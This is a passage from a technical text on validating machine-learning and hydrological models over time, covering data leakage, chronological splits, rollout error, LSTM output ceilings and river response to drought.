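Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, measured this effect on a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. They predicted the fuel flow of its main engines from speed, wind, waves and draft (the depth of the hull in the water), using about 3.9 million one-second readings from August 2024 to June 2025. Four of their six models were linear, including ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The other two, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The models treated each second as a separate row and did not receive past fuel flow.

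The study ran each model with default settings on a random 80:20 split of the training data, then on a chronological split of the same data. The study's $R^2$ has the same formula as Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE).

| Model | $R^2$, random split | $R^2$, chronological split | Root-mean-square error, random → chronological (litres per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17 → 188 |
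| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23 → 169 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77 → 65 |

Across ten random splits with different seeds, the standard deviation of the test error was below 0.08 litres per hour for every model. Every one of those splits has the same leak, so this stability does not make the scores trustworthy. The two tree models also reached a training $R^2$ above 0.98 under both protocols, so their training scores showed no sign of the problem.

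Ridge regression did better on the late period, so that period was not harder in general. A change in the denominator of $R^2$ does not explain the random forest's collapse either. The published scores imply that fuel flow had a standard deviation of about 161 litres per hour in the late test set and about 173 in the random one, a small difference beside the tenfold rise in the forest's error. The trees had fitted detail that held only among neighbouring seconds. Unlike a linear model, they also cannot predict outside the range of fuel flows in their training data.

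Leakage also affects the choice of model settings. Chittamuru and colleagues compared versions of XGBoost that differed only in the validation scheme used to tune them, testing each on a later hold-out period. Tuning by a form of rolling-origin testing gave an $R^2$ of 0.69, while tuning on contiguous blocks, with training data from both before and after each block, gave −0.004. Leave-one-year-out testing, which engineers also report for gas turbines, likewise allows training on years after the test year.

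The study included no recurrent network. An LSTM is flexible enough to memorise near-copies as the trees did, but these results do not show how much it would.

### One bearing, three protocols

In a second test of the same problem, *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) trained a network with both convolutional and recurrent (LSTM and GRU) layers. They used vibration readings from a NASA rig on which a bearing ran until it failed, and trained the network to identify the bearing's stage of wear from a window of 30 successive rows. They changed the split but kept the architecture and raw data the same.

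When the researchers split the rows at random before building windows, the network was 21.7% accurate in a single run, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four stages. When they built overlapping windows first and split those at random, accuracy rose to 99.90%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over five training runs.

For the third protocol, they cut the record into contiguous chunks, assigned whole chunks to training, validation or test, and built windows only inside each chunk, so windows in different sets shared no rows. With 16 large chunks, some validation and test sets lacked one or more stages, and accuracy averaged 13% with a standard deviation of 26 points. With 44 smaller chunks, every stage was present, and accuracy was 30.00 ± 15.49%. Individual runs ranged from 20% to 60%.

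The 99.9% accuracy is explained by the labels, which the researchers based on position in the run rather than on measured wear. In their final scheme, the first 55% of the rows are stage one, the next 25% stage two and the rest stage three. Neighbouring windows therefore have the same label except at two places in a record of almost 4,000 rows, and a network that copied the label of its nearest training window would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Without leakage, the network scored 30%, well below the 55% it would have scored by always answering "stage one". It had learned almost nothing that carried over from one part of this run to another. On simulated records of 100 aircraft engines, the same network reached 84% under the chunk protocol, so the low score is more likely due to the shortage of separate runs than to the architecture.

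Splitting the data into chunks removes the shared rows but does not test the network on a later regime. Shamim and colleagues assigned the chunks at random, so a test chunk from the middle of the bearing's life can have training chunks on both sides. A chronological split would not have worked either, because the first 70% of the run contains no examples of stage three and the last 15% contains only stage three. The run passes through each regime once, so it cannot show how well a network trained on one whole life would predict the next.

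### An LSTM that lost to the last observed value

A chronological split prevents the network from training on the future, but a poor score on the late data can still have several causes. ETTh1, a common forecasting benchmark, is one example. *Historical Inertia* (2021) describes it as two years of hourly readings from an electricity transformer in China, with oil temperature as the usual target. In *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport*, Le (2026) used it as a side check on a new training method. An LSTM with about 23,000 weights used 96 hours of data to forecast the next 96. Le trained it on the first 8,640 hours, validated it on the next 2,880 and tested it on the 2,880 after that.

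With ordinary gradient training, the validation MSE was 0.109 and the test MSE was 0.247, with a standard deviation of 0.023 between runs. Le's own training method gave almost the same errors, 0.109 and 0.253. Persistence had a much lower test MSE, 0.069. Le writes that a shift in level between the training and test periods may contribute, but that the experiment does not isolate the cause.

That caution is justified. A drop between validation and test is consistent with a change of regime, but the validation score may be too optimistic if it was used to choose which version of the network to keep. The training block covers twelve months of 30 days, so it includes each season only once, and the network could have fitted peculiarities of that year. Le also used standard or hand-picked settings without a systematic search, and a better-tuned LSTM might have lost by less.

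It is less likely that the test months were intrinsically hard to forecast, since repeating a single number gave an error of 0.069 in units of the training variance. Le does not report the LSTM's average error on the test months, which would help test whether a level shift explains the result. MSE is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so a constant offset of about 0.42 training standard deviations would add 0.18 to the MSE, which is the whole difference between the LSTM and persistence. If the LSTM's average error were close to zero, a simple shift in level could not be the explanation.

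### Errors that the forecast feeds back

In a closed-loop forecast, accuracy can fall with time even when the process has not changed. Samanta and Behera (2026), in *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, simulated the flow behind a cylinder, which sheds eddies at a regular rate. They compressed each snapshot of the flow to a few numbers and trained an LSTM to predict the next set from the previous 20. They used the first 60% of the record for training and validation, then ran the network on its own output for the last 40%, about 30 shedding cycles.

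The network's one-step validation error was about $10^{-6}$, and it reproduced the amplitude of the oscillation to within 0.15%. But its error grew about tenfold over the forecast, and 97–98% of the variance of that error came from timing. The network ran through the cycle slightly too fast or too slowly, and was off by 0.003 to 0.005 of a cycle by the end.

For a pure oscillation, the cost of such a delay is easy to compute. If the forecast has the right size but is out of step by an angle $\varphi$, then

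$$\mathrm{NSE} = 2\cos\varphi - 1$$

At the end of Samanta and Behera's forecasts, the phase error $\varphi$ was 0.02 to 0.03 radians, so the NSE was still above 0.999. At the same rate of drift, the NSE would reach zero in a forecast 35 to 50 times as long, when $\varphi = \pi/3$, a sixth of a cycle. Scored on a chronological split, the network would appear to work in the early period and fail in the late one, although the flow had followed the same law and rhythm throughout.

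One-step training does not prevent this because its inputs are all observed windows. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, prove that such training determines the best predictor only for windows that can occur in the data. Once the network's own output produces a window outside that set, two networks with identical one-step errors can give different forecasts. A new regime creates the same gap in the evidence, but here the network's own forecasts cause it.

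The same input can also have two correct next values. In the toy example of Green and colleagues, the pair (0, 1) occurs in the data, where the next value is −1, and also arises from the predictor's own output, where the correct next value is +1. A predictor that receives only these two numbers cannot be right in both cases.

On real data, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish observed windows from those the forecasting network had generated. The classifier did better further into the forecast, most clearly on ETTh1. Their main experiments used feedforward networks, but GRUs showed the same general patterns. Scheduled sampling, a common remedy that mixes generated windows into training, raised the feedforward network's forecast error on ETTh1 by 4–7%.

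### Separating the possible causes

A modeller who finds a high late error can refit the same kind of network on part of the late period and test it on another part. Write $E_{jk}$ for the error of a network trained on period $j$ and tested on unseen data from period $k$. The rise in error from the early to the late period then splits into two terms:

$$E_{12} - E_{11} = (E_{22} - E_{11}) + (E_{12} - E_{22})$$

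The first bracket measures how much harder the late period is for a network trained on it, and the second measures the error added by training on the early period instead. For the straight line fitted to $y = x^2$ in the previous section, the best line for each period has the same error, so the first bracket is zero and the whole rise in error comes from using the early fit. If the late data were only noisier, $E_{22}$ would be about as high as $E_{12}$, and a network trained on perfect early data would have done no better.

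The comparison is fair only if both networks train on records of similar length. Late data are usually scarce, and a network refitted on a few months may do badly for that reason alone, which makes the late period look harder than it is. The unseen data for $E_{11}$ must also form a contiguous block, since randomly chosen windows would leak information from the training data. If $E_{11}$ is far above the training error, the network has overfitted, and the late score would have been poor even without a change of regime.

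Refitting a model to each period does not distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. In both the straight-line fit to $x^2$ and the $y = ax$ example where $a$ doubles, the model fits well within each period and fails across them. Fitting one flexible model to both periods together can tell the two cases apart. A quadratic fits $x^2$ in both periods with no error, but no single function of $x$ fits $y = ax$ both before and after $a$ doubles.

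A simple baseline, scored on the same dates, shows whether the later period became less predictable. If the error of a persistence forecast doubles along with the network's, the later values are probably harder for any model to predict. The baseline must suit the process. For the steady wake, Samanta and Behera found that repeating the last full cycle was about as good as their correction for the timing error. When they varied the inflow speed by 5%, so that the rhythm kept changing, the same baseline did more than ten times worse. Their correction, which estimates the drift from 150 steps of true data, still removed about half of the error.

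Baselines can also help show when a low $R^2$ reflects little variance in the test data rather than a poor model. Chittamuru and colleagues tried a scheme that trains and tests each model inside short blocks of the record. Almost every model had a negative average $R^2$, including a physical formula with three coefficients, which scored −2.78. A formula that simple has little capacity to overfit. Fuel flow varied little within each short test stretch, so even a modest mean squared error exceeded the variance and made $R^2$ negative. Yet errors in litres per hour were often lowest under this scheme.

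For forecasts, the modeller can also compare one-step error, where the network receives the true previous values throughout the late period, with closed-loop error, where it receives its own predictions. If only the closed-loop error grows, feedback is the likely cause. Starting closed-loop forecasts at many dates gives a clearer answer, because each error then has both a date and a lead time (the number of steps since the last observation). Feedback makes the error grow with lead time whatever the start date, while a change of regime raises the error at a fixed lead time as the dates advance.

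The causes can act together, since a small regime change may push a closed-loop forecast off course much sooner. A flat one-step error is also weak evidence of stability on a slow river, because yesterday's flow predicts today's well under almost any regime. The modeller should therefore compare that error with the error of a persistence forecast on the same dates.

### Wet and dry years in both sets

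Some hydrologists avoid the test that Klemeš recommended. Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*, trained conceptual river models and small LSTMs on 15 catchments in the United States, with 20 years of data for each. They ranked the years by total flow, put the wettest and the driest into the training set, and put the next most extreme pair into the evaluation set. They repeated this until the training set had 12 years and the evaluation set had 8. They did this so that both sets would represent the full range of conditions and neither would be biased towards wet or dry years.

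Using balanced sets is a sensible way to compare models or training losses, which was the purpose of the study. If model A beats model B on an unusually wet test set, the ranking may reverse in a dry decade, and balancing the sets reduces that risk. Training on the extremes also makes the best use of scarce data, because an operational model should learn from every drought in the record.

The same arrangement prevents the evaluation from testing transfer to new conditions, because the wettest and driest years are always in the training set and no evaluation year can have a total flow outside the training range. It can also hide a changed response. In the example where $a$ doubles halfway through the record, suppose both sets contain equal numbers of early and late observations. The compromise $1.5x$ then has an NSE of 0.69 in both, so comparing the scores does not reveal that the relation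 changed. A chronological split of the same data would expose the change.

Allocating whole years also leaves some overlap for recurrent networks with long windows. If years start in January, a 365-day window that ends on 1 March contains about ten months of the previous year. When that year is in the training set, the evaluation input includes weather the network was trained on, although the flows to be predicted are new.

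The differential test also has drawbacks. It withholds the dry years from which the final model would learn most, so it may understate how well a network trained on the whole record would handle the next dry spell of ordinary severity. A test on scattered dry years will miss any change in a river's response that appears only after several dry years in a row, as groundwater falls. The 1996 split in the Australian study by Clark and colleagues comes closer to testing for such a change, because it keeps the years in order and happens to place the long drought in the test period.

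A split with balanced years suits comparisons of methods within the observed climate, while a differential or chronological test suits claims about conditions that the record has barely sampled. When the record is long enough, modellers can report both scores, and a large difference between them is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating.

### A single future

A chronological split tests the network only on the period that happened to follow the training data. On the icebreaker, the average draft stayed at 5.995 metres throughout the final hold-out period, although the training data contained several loading conditions. The split therefore tested the models at only one load, and they might have ranked differently on another voyage. Chittamuru and colleagues attribute the trees' weak results partly to the narrow range of the data, which cover one ship for one year.

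Ten years of daily forecasts provide far fewer than 3,650 independent trials, so test results are less precise than the number of test rows suggests. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Popa, Basu and Wells, 2026) studies prediction intervals for a relative of the reservoir computer that replaces the random network with explicit past values and their products. Its theory treats forecast windows as independent only if the retained windows are far apart. A gap between the training and test blocks is not enough, because overlapping windows inside the test block still depend on one another.

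Chittamuru and colleagues cut the hold-out period into 100 blocks and compared the models' average errors in each block. Ridge regression had the lower error in 62 to 77 of the blocks, depending on the settings and which model it was compared with. This supports the ranking within that period, but all 100 blocks came from the same stretch of one ship's operation.

Rolling-origin testing covers more future periods than a single split, and the spread of its scores is often more informative than their average. But successive rounds share most of their training data, and they all come from one history. If a 40-year river record contains a single decade-long drought, only the rounds with test periods in that drought measure how well the model transfers from wet to dry conditions, and in the later of those rounds the training set already includes part of the drought. Adding catchments provides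 less independent evidence if they all went through the same drought.

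## The upper limit on an LSTM's output beyond the training range

An LSTM with a linear output layer has a largest possible prediction, which is set entirely by its trained weights. This limit is one cause of error on later data, and a modeller can check for it before those data exist. In some published networks, the limit is well below floods in the training data.

### Deriving the limit

Kratzert and colleagues derive the limit in their 2024 paper on single-basin training. Each element $h_i$ of the hidden state is an output gate between 0 and 1 times $\tanh(c_i)$, so its size stays below 1, whatever the weather. The output layer multiplies each $h_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds a constant $b_d$. The sum would be largest if every positive weight met a hidden value near 1 and every negative weight met one near −1, so

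$$\hat{y} < b_d + \sum_i |w_i|$$

This bound is in the standardised units of the training targets. If the flows in the training period had mean $\mu_y$ and standard deviation $s_y$, the limit in physical units is

$$y_{\max} = \mu_y + s_y\left(b_d + \sum_i |w_i|\right)$$

For example, a network with three hidden units, output weights of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.8, and a constant of 0.1 has a standardised limit of 4.4, which is the sum of the absolute weights (4.3) and the constant. If the training flows averaged 2 mm a day with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the network can never predict more than 2 + 4 × 4.4 = 19.6 mm a day. (Hydrologists express flow as a depth of water spread over the catchment, which makes it comparable with rainfall.) A flood of 30 mm a day has a standardised value of 7, so the network cannot predict it, whatever the weather inputs.

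Predictions usually stay below the limit, because reaching it would require all the hidden units to take their most favourable values at once. If the three units settle at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 in very wet weather, the second unit subtracts from the flow instead of adding to it, and the prediction is 0.1 + 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.72 = 2.32, or about 11 mm a day.

The same formula holds for a GRU with a linear output layer. Its hidden state is a running weighted average of hyperbolic tangents, so it also stays between −1 and 1.

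The upper limit matters when a later regime brings larger outputs than the earlier one, as a wetter climate or a rarer storm would. A drought lowers flow instead. The network also has a lower limit, $b_d - \sum_i |w_i|$, but in the example that corresponds to −14.8 mm a day, and river flow can't fall below zero.

### One river or many

The size of the output weights depends on the flows in the training data. Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM on each of 531 catchments in the United States and one LSTM on all of them together. They compared each network's limit with the flows observed in a ten-year test period, which came before the training years. More than 6,000 daily flows exceeded the limit of the network trained only on the catchment where they occurred, but only 10 exceeded the limit of the joint network.

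These 6,000-plus days are about 0.3% of the daily values, but they include the most important floods. The contrast may be partly due to network size as well as the variety of the data, since the single-catchment networks had 8, 16 or 32 hidden units and the joint network had 256, giving it many more weights to add up. The effects of size and data are hard to separate in practice, because a network with 256 units would easily overfit ten years of one river's record.

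The joint network was also more accurate overall. Median NSE rose steadily as the training groups grew, and was still rising at 531 catchments. Two conventional river models, by contrast, did better when calibrated to one catchment at a time. Kratzert and colleagues therefore advise training LSTMs on hundreds of catchments, even if only one is of interest. Of 150 papers they surveyed from 2021 to 2023, 122 used models trained on individual catchments, as did the Australian study of the Millennium Drought.

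The advice has exceptions, because in some places the joint network performed worse than a network trained on fewer catchments, and the team found no reliable way to predict where.

The argument for training on a wide range of catchments is that, when regimes change, it can turn extrapolation in time into interpolation between places. A catchment that becomes wetter may start to behave like another that was wet throughout the training years. This requires at least one training catchment to respond as the changed catchment will. The inputs must also reflect the change. The fixed attributes used to identify the kind of catchment include mean rainfall and aridity, and if the modeller leaves these at their historical values, they will describe the old climate.

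### Design storms in Switzerland

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, tested how an LSTM responds to storms larger than those in its record. They trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden units, on data from 196 Swiss catchments from October 1995 to September 2005, and tested their average on data from October 2010 to September 2015.

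For comparison, they trained a hybrid model that combines an LSTM with HBV, a conceptual river model. HBV moves water between a few stores and releases it from each store roughly in proportion to what the store holds. The hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV in parallel, and the LSTM supplies their parameters, 210 in all. The LSTM cannot set the flow directly, and the HBV copies can gain or lose water only through the processes they represent.

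The plain LSTM did better than the hybrid on the real weather of the test period, with a median NSE of 0.84 against 0.79. HBV alone, calibrated separately to each catchment, reached 0.64.

The researchers then replaced observed rain with design storms in 25 catchments that had a weather station inside or within 2.5 km. They did this for 201 days whose rain was in the top 0.5% for the test period. Design storms are the Swiss weather service's estimates of the rainfall that occurs on average once in 50, 100 or 300 years. Each storm lasted one, three or five days, and all the other inputs stayed as observed.

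The five LSTMs had an average output limit of 73 mm a day. The highest flow they simulated was 60 mm a day, in response to 304 mm of rain in one day in Magliaso-Ponte, a southern Swiss catchment. Baste and colleagues then tried up to 1,000 mm of rain a day for three and five days, far beyond anything plausible in Switzerland, and the simulated flow still did not exceed 60 mm a day.

The training data contained 66 days with flows above 73 mm, including a flood of 183 mm a day on a stream near Alpnach in August 2005. That flood is stronger evidence than the design storms that the ceiling is wrong for some catchments, because the design storms have no observed flows to compare with.

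The simulated flow also responded less and less as it neared the upper limit. The table shows the increases in rainfall and simulated flow from the 50-year storm to the 300-year storm.

| | Rainfall | LSTM flow | Hybrid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three one-day storms with the highest flows | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| Storm with the highest flow in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the first row, the LSTM's flow per millimetre of rain dropped by about a quarter. Hydrologists expect this ratio to rise in heavy storms, because more of the ground becomes saturated and sheds further rain directly into streams. Baste and colleagues regard this as the reasonable assumption, though they allow that real catchments may sometimes depart from it.

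The three storms in the first row show the ceiling most clearly, but the second row is a fairer measure of the typical effect near the ceiling. In catchments that produce little runoff, the LSTM often simulated higher flows than the hybrid and showed no pronounced flattening.

The hybrid's advantage is also limited. Its highest simulated flow was 144 mm a day, below the 183 mm in the training data, and its response was close to a straight line, whereas the theory predicts an upward curve. The LSTM inside the hybrid also saturated during the storms, which left the HBV parameters almost constant, and the physical equations then scaled the flow with the rain. The experiment has two weaknesses that affect both models. It used rain from a single station, whereas the training data used catchment averages, and it changed the rain without changing temperature or sunshine, which breaks the usual relations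 between the inputs.

### Why the flow stops rising before the cells saturate

A natural explanation for the flattening is that the cell states become so large that their hyperbolic tangents are all close to 1 or −1. Baste and colleagues tested this by counting the saturated hidden units, those for which $|\tanh(c_i)|$ was at least 0.9. With the real rainfall on the 201 days, an average of 19% to 58% of the 64 units were already saturated. For the design storms, they list the counts in three catchments, and the figures below are the highest among the five networks.

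| Saturated units out of 64 | One day, 50-year | One day, 300-year | Three days, 50-year | Three days, 300-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andermatt | 37 | 34 | 45 | 45 |
| Pollegio-Campagna | 32 | 32 | 51 | 50 |
| Magliaso-Ponte | 48 | 48 | 50 | 51 |

In the one-day storms, between a quarter and a half of the units remained unsaturated, and heavier rain did not saturate any more of them. Even 1,000 mm in a single day did not bring the network close to full saturation.

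The way a cell state accumulates explains part of this. Each day adds the input gate times the candidate update, $i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$. Both factors are smaller than 1 in size, so one day can add less than 1 to any cell state, however much rain falls. A cell state counts as saturated when it reaches 1.47 in size, so a cell that starts at zero cannot saturate in one day, and its hyperbolic tangent can reach only 0.76. In three days, the cell state can climb almost to 3, where the hyperbolic tangent is 0.995. This fits the higher counts for three-day storms, especially at Pollegio-Campagna.

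Baste and colleagues found that the gates also kept most one-day design storms from reaching the cell state, because the input gate blocked them or the forget gate discarded most of the stored history. That history matters because the wetness of the ground before a storm affects how much rain runs off.

A gate can work well throughout the training range and still close in a larger storm. Suppose that one cell's input gate has a bias of 3 and a weight of −0.3 on standardised rainfall, and that daily rain averages 4 mm with a standard deviation of 9 mm. On a day with 60 mm of rain, the gate's value is about 0.76. On a day with 304 mm, it falls to about 0.001, and the cell takes in almost none of the new input from the largest storm so far. The negative weight may have been a small correction that improved the fit on ordinary wet days in the training data.

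The number of saturated cells is a poor guide to the size of the error. Three-day storms saturated more cells than one-day storms, but the gap between the LSTM and the hybrid was much smaller for three-day storms, and smaller again for five-day storms. Longer storms have less intense rain each day, so the gates pass more of it, and the flow the network has to predict is also lower.

### Larger networks, more data and a different loss

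Baste and colleagues also tried to raise the LSTM's output limit by increasing the number of hidden units to 256 and by adding the 531 American catchments to the Swiss training data. All flows in the table are in millimetres a day.

| Network | Theoretical limit | Highest simulated flow | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 units, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
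| 64 units, Swiss and US data | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 units, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Adding units and adding American data both raised the highest simulated flow, but by less than the theoretical limit rose. On the Swiss data, quadrupling the number of units raised the limit by 64% and the highest flow by 25%. With 64 units, adding the American data raised the highest flow by 40%, although the networks trained on both countries received fewer kinds of input. Even the best network simulated at most 110 mm a day, and its simulated flow levelled off as storms got heavier.

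Checking only the theoretical limit could mislead a modeller. The 256-unit network trained on both countries has a theoretical limit of 194 mm a day, above the Alpnach flood, but its output never came near that value in the experiments. Feeding the trained network increasingly large storms gives a more realistic limit.

Adding 0.2 times the largest squared error to the MSE training loss raised the theoretical limit to at least 100 mm a day. But for the three strongest 300-year storms, the simulated flows rose only from 48 to 53, 43 to 44 and 60 to 63 mm a day, and the median NSE in the ordinary test fell from 0.84 to 0.75.

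Changing the architecture was even less successful. When the researchers replaced the hyperbolic tangent in the hidden state with a function that does not saturate, training became unstable. They also tried the sLSTM, from the newer xLSTM family, whose input and forget gates use exponentials and so have no upper bound. Its upper limit on output was lower, at 66 mm a day, and it simulated less flow in all three storms (40, 36 and 52 mm).

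The sLSTM's equations show why exponential gates do not remove the ceiling. The network keeps a second running total, $n_t$, and divides the cell state by it:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad n_t = f_t \odot n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

The candidate $z_t$ is a hyperbolic tangent, so the ratio $c_t/n_t$, a weighted average of all past candidates, stays between −1 and 1, and the limit formula applies as before. An extreme day can dominate the average, which may help its signal get through the gates, but it cannot push the average outside that range. This was one test with settings carried over from the ordinary LSTM, so a tuned sLSTM might do better within its limit.

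Baste and colleagues blame the training procedure at least as much as the architecture. The output weights can take any value during training, so the LSTM's design did not prevent them from growing large enough to output 183 mm. The network processed the Alpnach flood 20 times, once per pass through the data, but its weights did not grow enough.

One reason they suggest is rarity, since the 66 days above 73 mm make up about 0.01% of the training data. In such floods, water may reach the river over the surface instead of through the soil, so fitting them could require a different mapping and reduce accuracy on ordinary days. They also point to noisy measurements and the squared-error loss, but their experiments cannot separate these causes.

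Squared error alone should push a network towards fitting floods, but it leads to underestimating them when the inputs don't identify which storms will cause them. Suppose the network can't distinguish between ten recorded storms, nine of which led to a flow of 40 mm a day and one to 180 mm. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, 54 mm. Training on such data does little to enlarge the output weights, so the low ceiling is partly a result of the underestimates. The experiment with the modified loss is consistent with this explanation, since it raised the ceiling a good deal but the predictions very little.

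### Tests that withhold real floods

Other studies have reached more favourable conclusions about LSTMs and extremes. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested whether data-driven models become unreliable outside their training range, as is commonly feared. They estimated how often floods of each size occur in each of 498 American catchments. They then trained only on years whose largest flood was of a size expected at least once every five years on average, and tested on years with rarer floods. This is a version of the differential split-sample test that separates years by flood size instead of by whether they were wet or dry.

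The LSTM was compared with the Sacramento model, a conceptual model calibrated to the same years, and with the US National Water Model, a process-based model run by the government. The first column of scores in the table comes from a separate chronological test, in which the LSTM and the Sacramento model were fitted to data from 1981–1995. All values are medians over the catchments.

| Model | NSE, chronological test on 1996–2014 | NSE, years with withheld floods | Bias in the highest 2% of flows, withheld floods |
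|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% |

Flows vary more in wet years, so the higher NSE in the flood years does not mean that floods are easier to predict. Comparing the models is more informative, and the LSTM did best overall. Its average error in the size of the annual flood peak was the smallest in most categories of flood. The National Water Model did slightly better for floods expected once in 25 to 100 years, but its developers had calibrated it on 2009–2013 without excluding extremes. All three models underestimated the highest flows.

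The two studies define an extreme flood differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the output limit found in the Swiss catchments. Frame and colleagues withheld floods that were rare for their own catchment. A once-in-50-years flood on a dry river may be smaller, measured as runoff depth over the catchment, than an ordinary flood on a wet one, and the network had trained on both rivers. For most catchments, the withheld floods were therefore probably well below the network's limit. Baste and colleagues instead pushed the predictions for individual catchments towards the largest flows the network could produce.

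*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same test on 531 American catchments and added the hybrid of an LSTM and HBV. It left a 365-day gap between training and test years so that the LSTM's input windows could not overlap. Over the whole test set, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. For floods rarer than once in 25 years, the differences between the LSTM and the hybrid were smaller than the differences between training runs with different random starting weights. Every model had large errors, which approached 60% of the peak for the rarest floods.

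The LSTM in this study had a theoretical limit of 83.9 mm a day, and its highest prediction was 78.9. The limit visibly worsened its predictions in the Pacific Northwest, where rain is heavy and floods are large. Among the ten catchments there with the worst errors on floods expected less than once a century, seven had flows above the limit, which the LSTM could not have predicted from any weather input. The hybrid did better than the LSTM in that region, but the LSTM did better in the dry centre of the country. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the LSTM's advantage there to the structure of HBV, which routes all water through its stores and has no fast path for runoff from intense rain on dry ground.

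Withholding floods from training also lowers the upper limit on the network's output, because the network never has to fit large targets. A modeller would train on every flood in the record, so the test overstates the problem for a deployed network. But the Swiss networks show that including the floods does not remove the problem, at least with 196 catchments.

The hybrid's output has no theoretical upper limit, but it too underestimated the largest floods. One of its changing parameters, which controls how fast rain refills the stores, reached the edge of its permitted range in intense storms. In two Oregon catchments, more water flowed out of the river during the event than was recorded as rain. If the gauges missed some of the rain, a model that conserves water cannot make up the difference, while an LSTM can learn to correct a consistent error. The missing water could also have been melting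 snow, which HBV's simple snow routine failed to reproduce.

In the newest comparison, Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026) report in *Physics-informed, Differentiable hydrologic models for capturing unseen extreme events* that a hybrid built on HBV underestimated unseen flood peaks less than an LSTM did. They hypothesise that this is because HBV conserves water and its flows are proportional to the amount of water stored.

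Conservation of water alone is unlikely to explain the hybrid's performance, since an LSTM that Frame and colleagues constrained to conserve water had a median NSE of 0.77 on withheld floods, worse than the ordinary LSTM. The hybrid's proportional release of water is a more plausible cause, because it lets the response keep growing with the storm, while the LSTM's response must eventually level off.

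## Rivers entering drought and tokamaks with a new wall

Some records contain a real change of regime. Rivers in south-eastern Australia entered the Millennium Drought in about 1997, and operators replaced the inner walls of two tokamaks partway through their experiments. Researchers trained networks on data from before each change, then ran them without retraining on data from after it. Some networks lost almost no accuracy, but one lost most of its skill.

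### The same rain, less river flow

Rain on a catchment evaporates, returns to the air through plants, runs quickly into streams, or soaks down to the groundwater, which feeds the river slowly between storms. A single dry year mostly reduces the total amount of water. A long drought can also change the share that takes each path, because the ground dries to a greater depth.

In a hypothetical catchment, 700 mm of rain falls in a year. Evaporation and plants take 600 mm, 40 mm runs off quickly, and 60 mm reaches the groundwater. In a wet decade the groundwater level is steady, so the same amount drains into the river and the year's flow is 100 mm. After several years of drought, the water table is below the river bed. If 700 mm of rain falls the next year, the 60 mm refills the ground and the river carries only 40 mm. A model that learned the wet-decade relation would predict 100 mm, 2.5 times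 the true flow.

Whether this is concept drift depends partly on what the model can observe or remember. It is concept drift for a model that receives only recent weather, but the same law would hold throughout for a model that accurately tracked groundwater.

*“Naïve” inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient* (Trotter, Saft and colleagues, 2021) covers 155 catchments in the Australian state of Victoria. Earlier research had detected a shift in the relation between rainfall and runoff in two-thirds of them, and only half of those recovered in the decade after the drought. A water store that refills when the rain returns could explain the recoveries. In the catchments that did not recover, either the deficit was very large or something more lasting had changed, such as the vegetation.

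Trotter and colleagues tested the common assumption that a river model will perform well in future droughts once its calibration record includes one. They calibrated five conceptual models, with 4 to 15 parameters each, on the years up to 1996 and then on the years up to 2009. The drought made up 29% of the longer record on average. As a benchmark, they calibrated each model on the drought years alone. They scored the models by the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines errors in the mean, the variability and the correlation with observed flow, and equals 1 for a perfect simulation.

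The models calibrated on pre-drought years overestimated flows during the drought, when their median KGE ranged from 0.17 to 0.63. Including the drought in the calibration raised the median by 0.012 on average, which closed 1.9% of the gap to the benchmark. None of the improvements was statistically significant, even though testing the models on years used in their calibration gave them an advantage.

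Each model could therefore fit the drought much better with separate parameters for that period, but a single set of parameters did not fit both periods well. A rigid model can fail in this way even when the law is constant, as the straight line fitted to $x^2$ did, so the result does not prove that the response changed. Trotter and colleagues leave open whether the models' structures are inadequate or the calibration gave too little weight to dry years. None of their models was a neural network.

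### One small network per river

Clark and colleagues compared their 496 LSTMs with WAPABA, a five-parameter monthly water-balance model that divides each month's rain among evaporation, soil moisture, fast runoff and a groundwater store that drains into the river. They fitted both models to the same months and minimised the same loss, the mean absolute error of the square root of the flow. Each LSTM had ten hidden units. They chose the LSTM settings by a search on one catchment and used them in every catchment, because they wanted to know what a non-expert could expect from basic use.

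The table gives medians over the catchments for the test period, which included the drought.

| Measure | LSTM | WAPABA |
|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| NSE of reciprocal flows, which emphasises low flows | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Simulated mean flow divided by observed mean | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Simulated variability divided by observed variability | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Correlation with observed flow | 0.90 | 0.90 |

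The LSTM was slightly ahead, but its lead had been larger in training. To compare the squared errors $E_W$ of WAPABA and $E_L$ of the LSTM in one catchment, Clark and colleagues used the index

$$\frac{E_W - E_L}{E_W + E_L}$$

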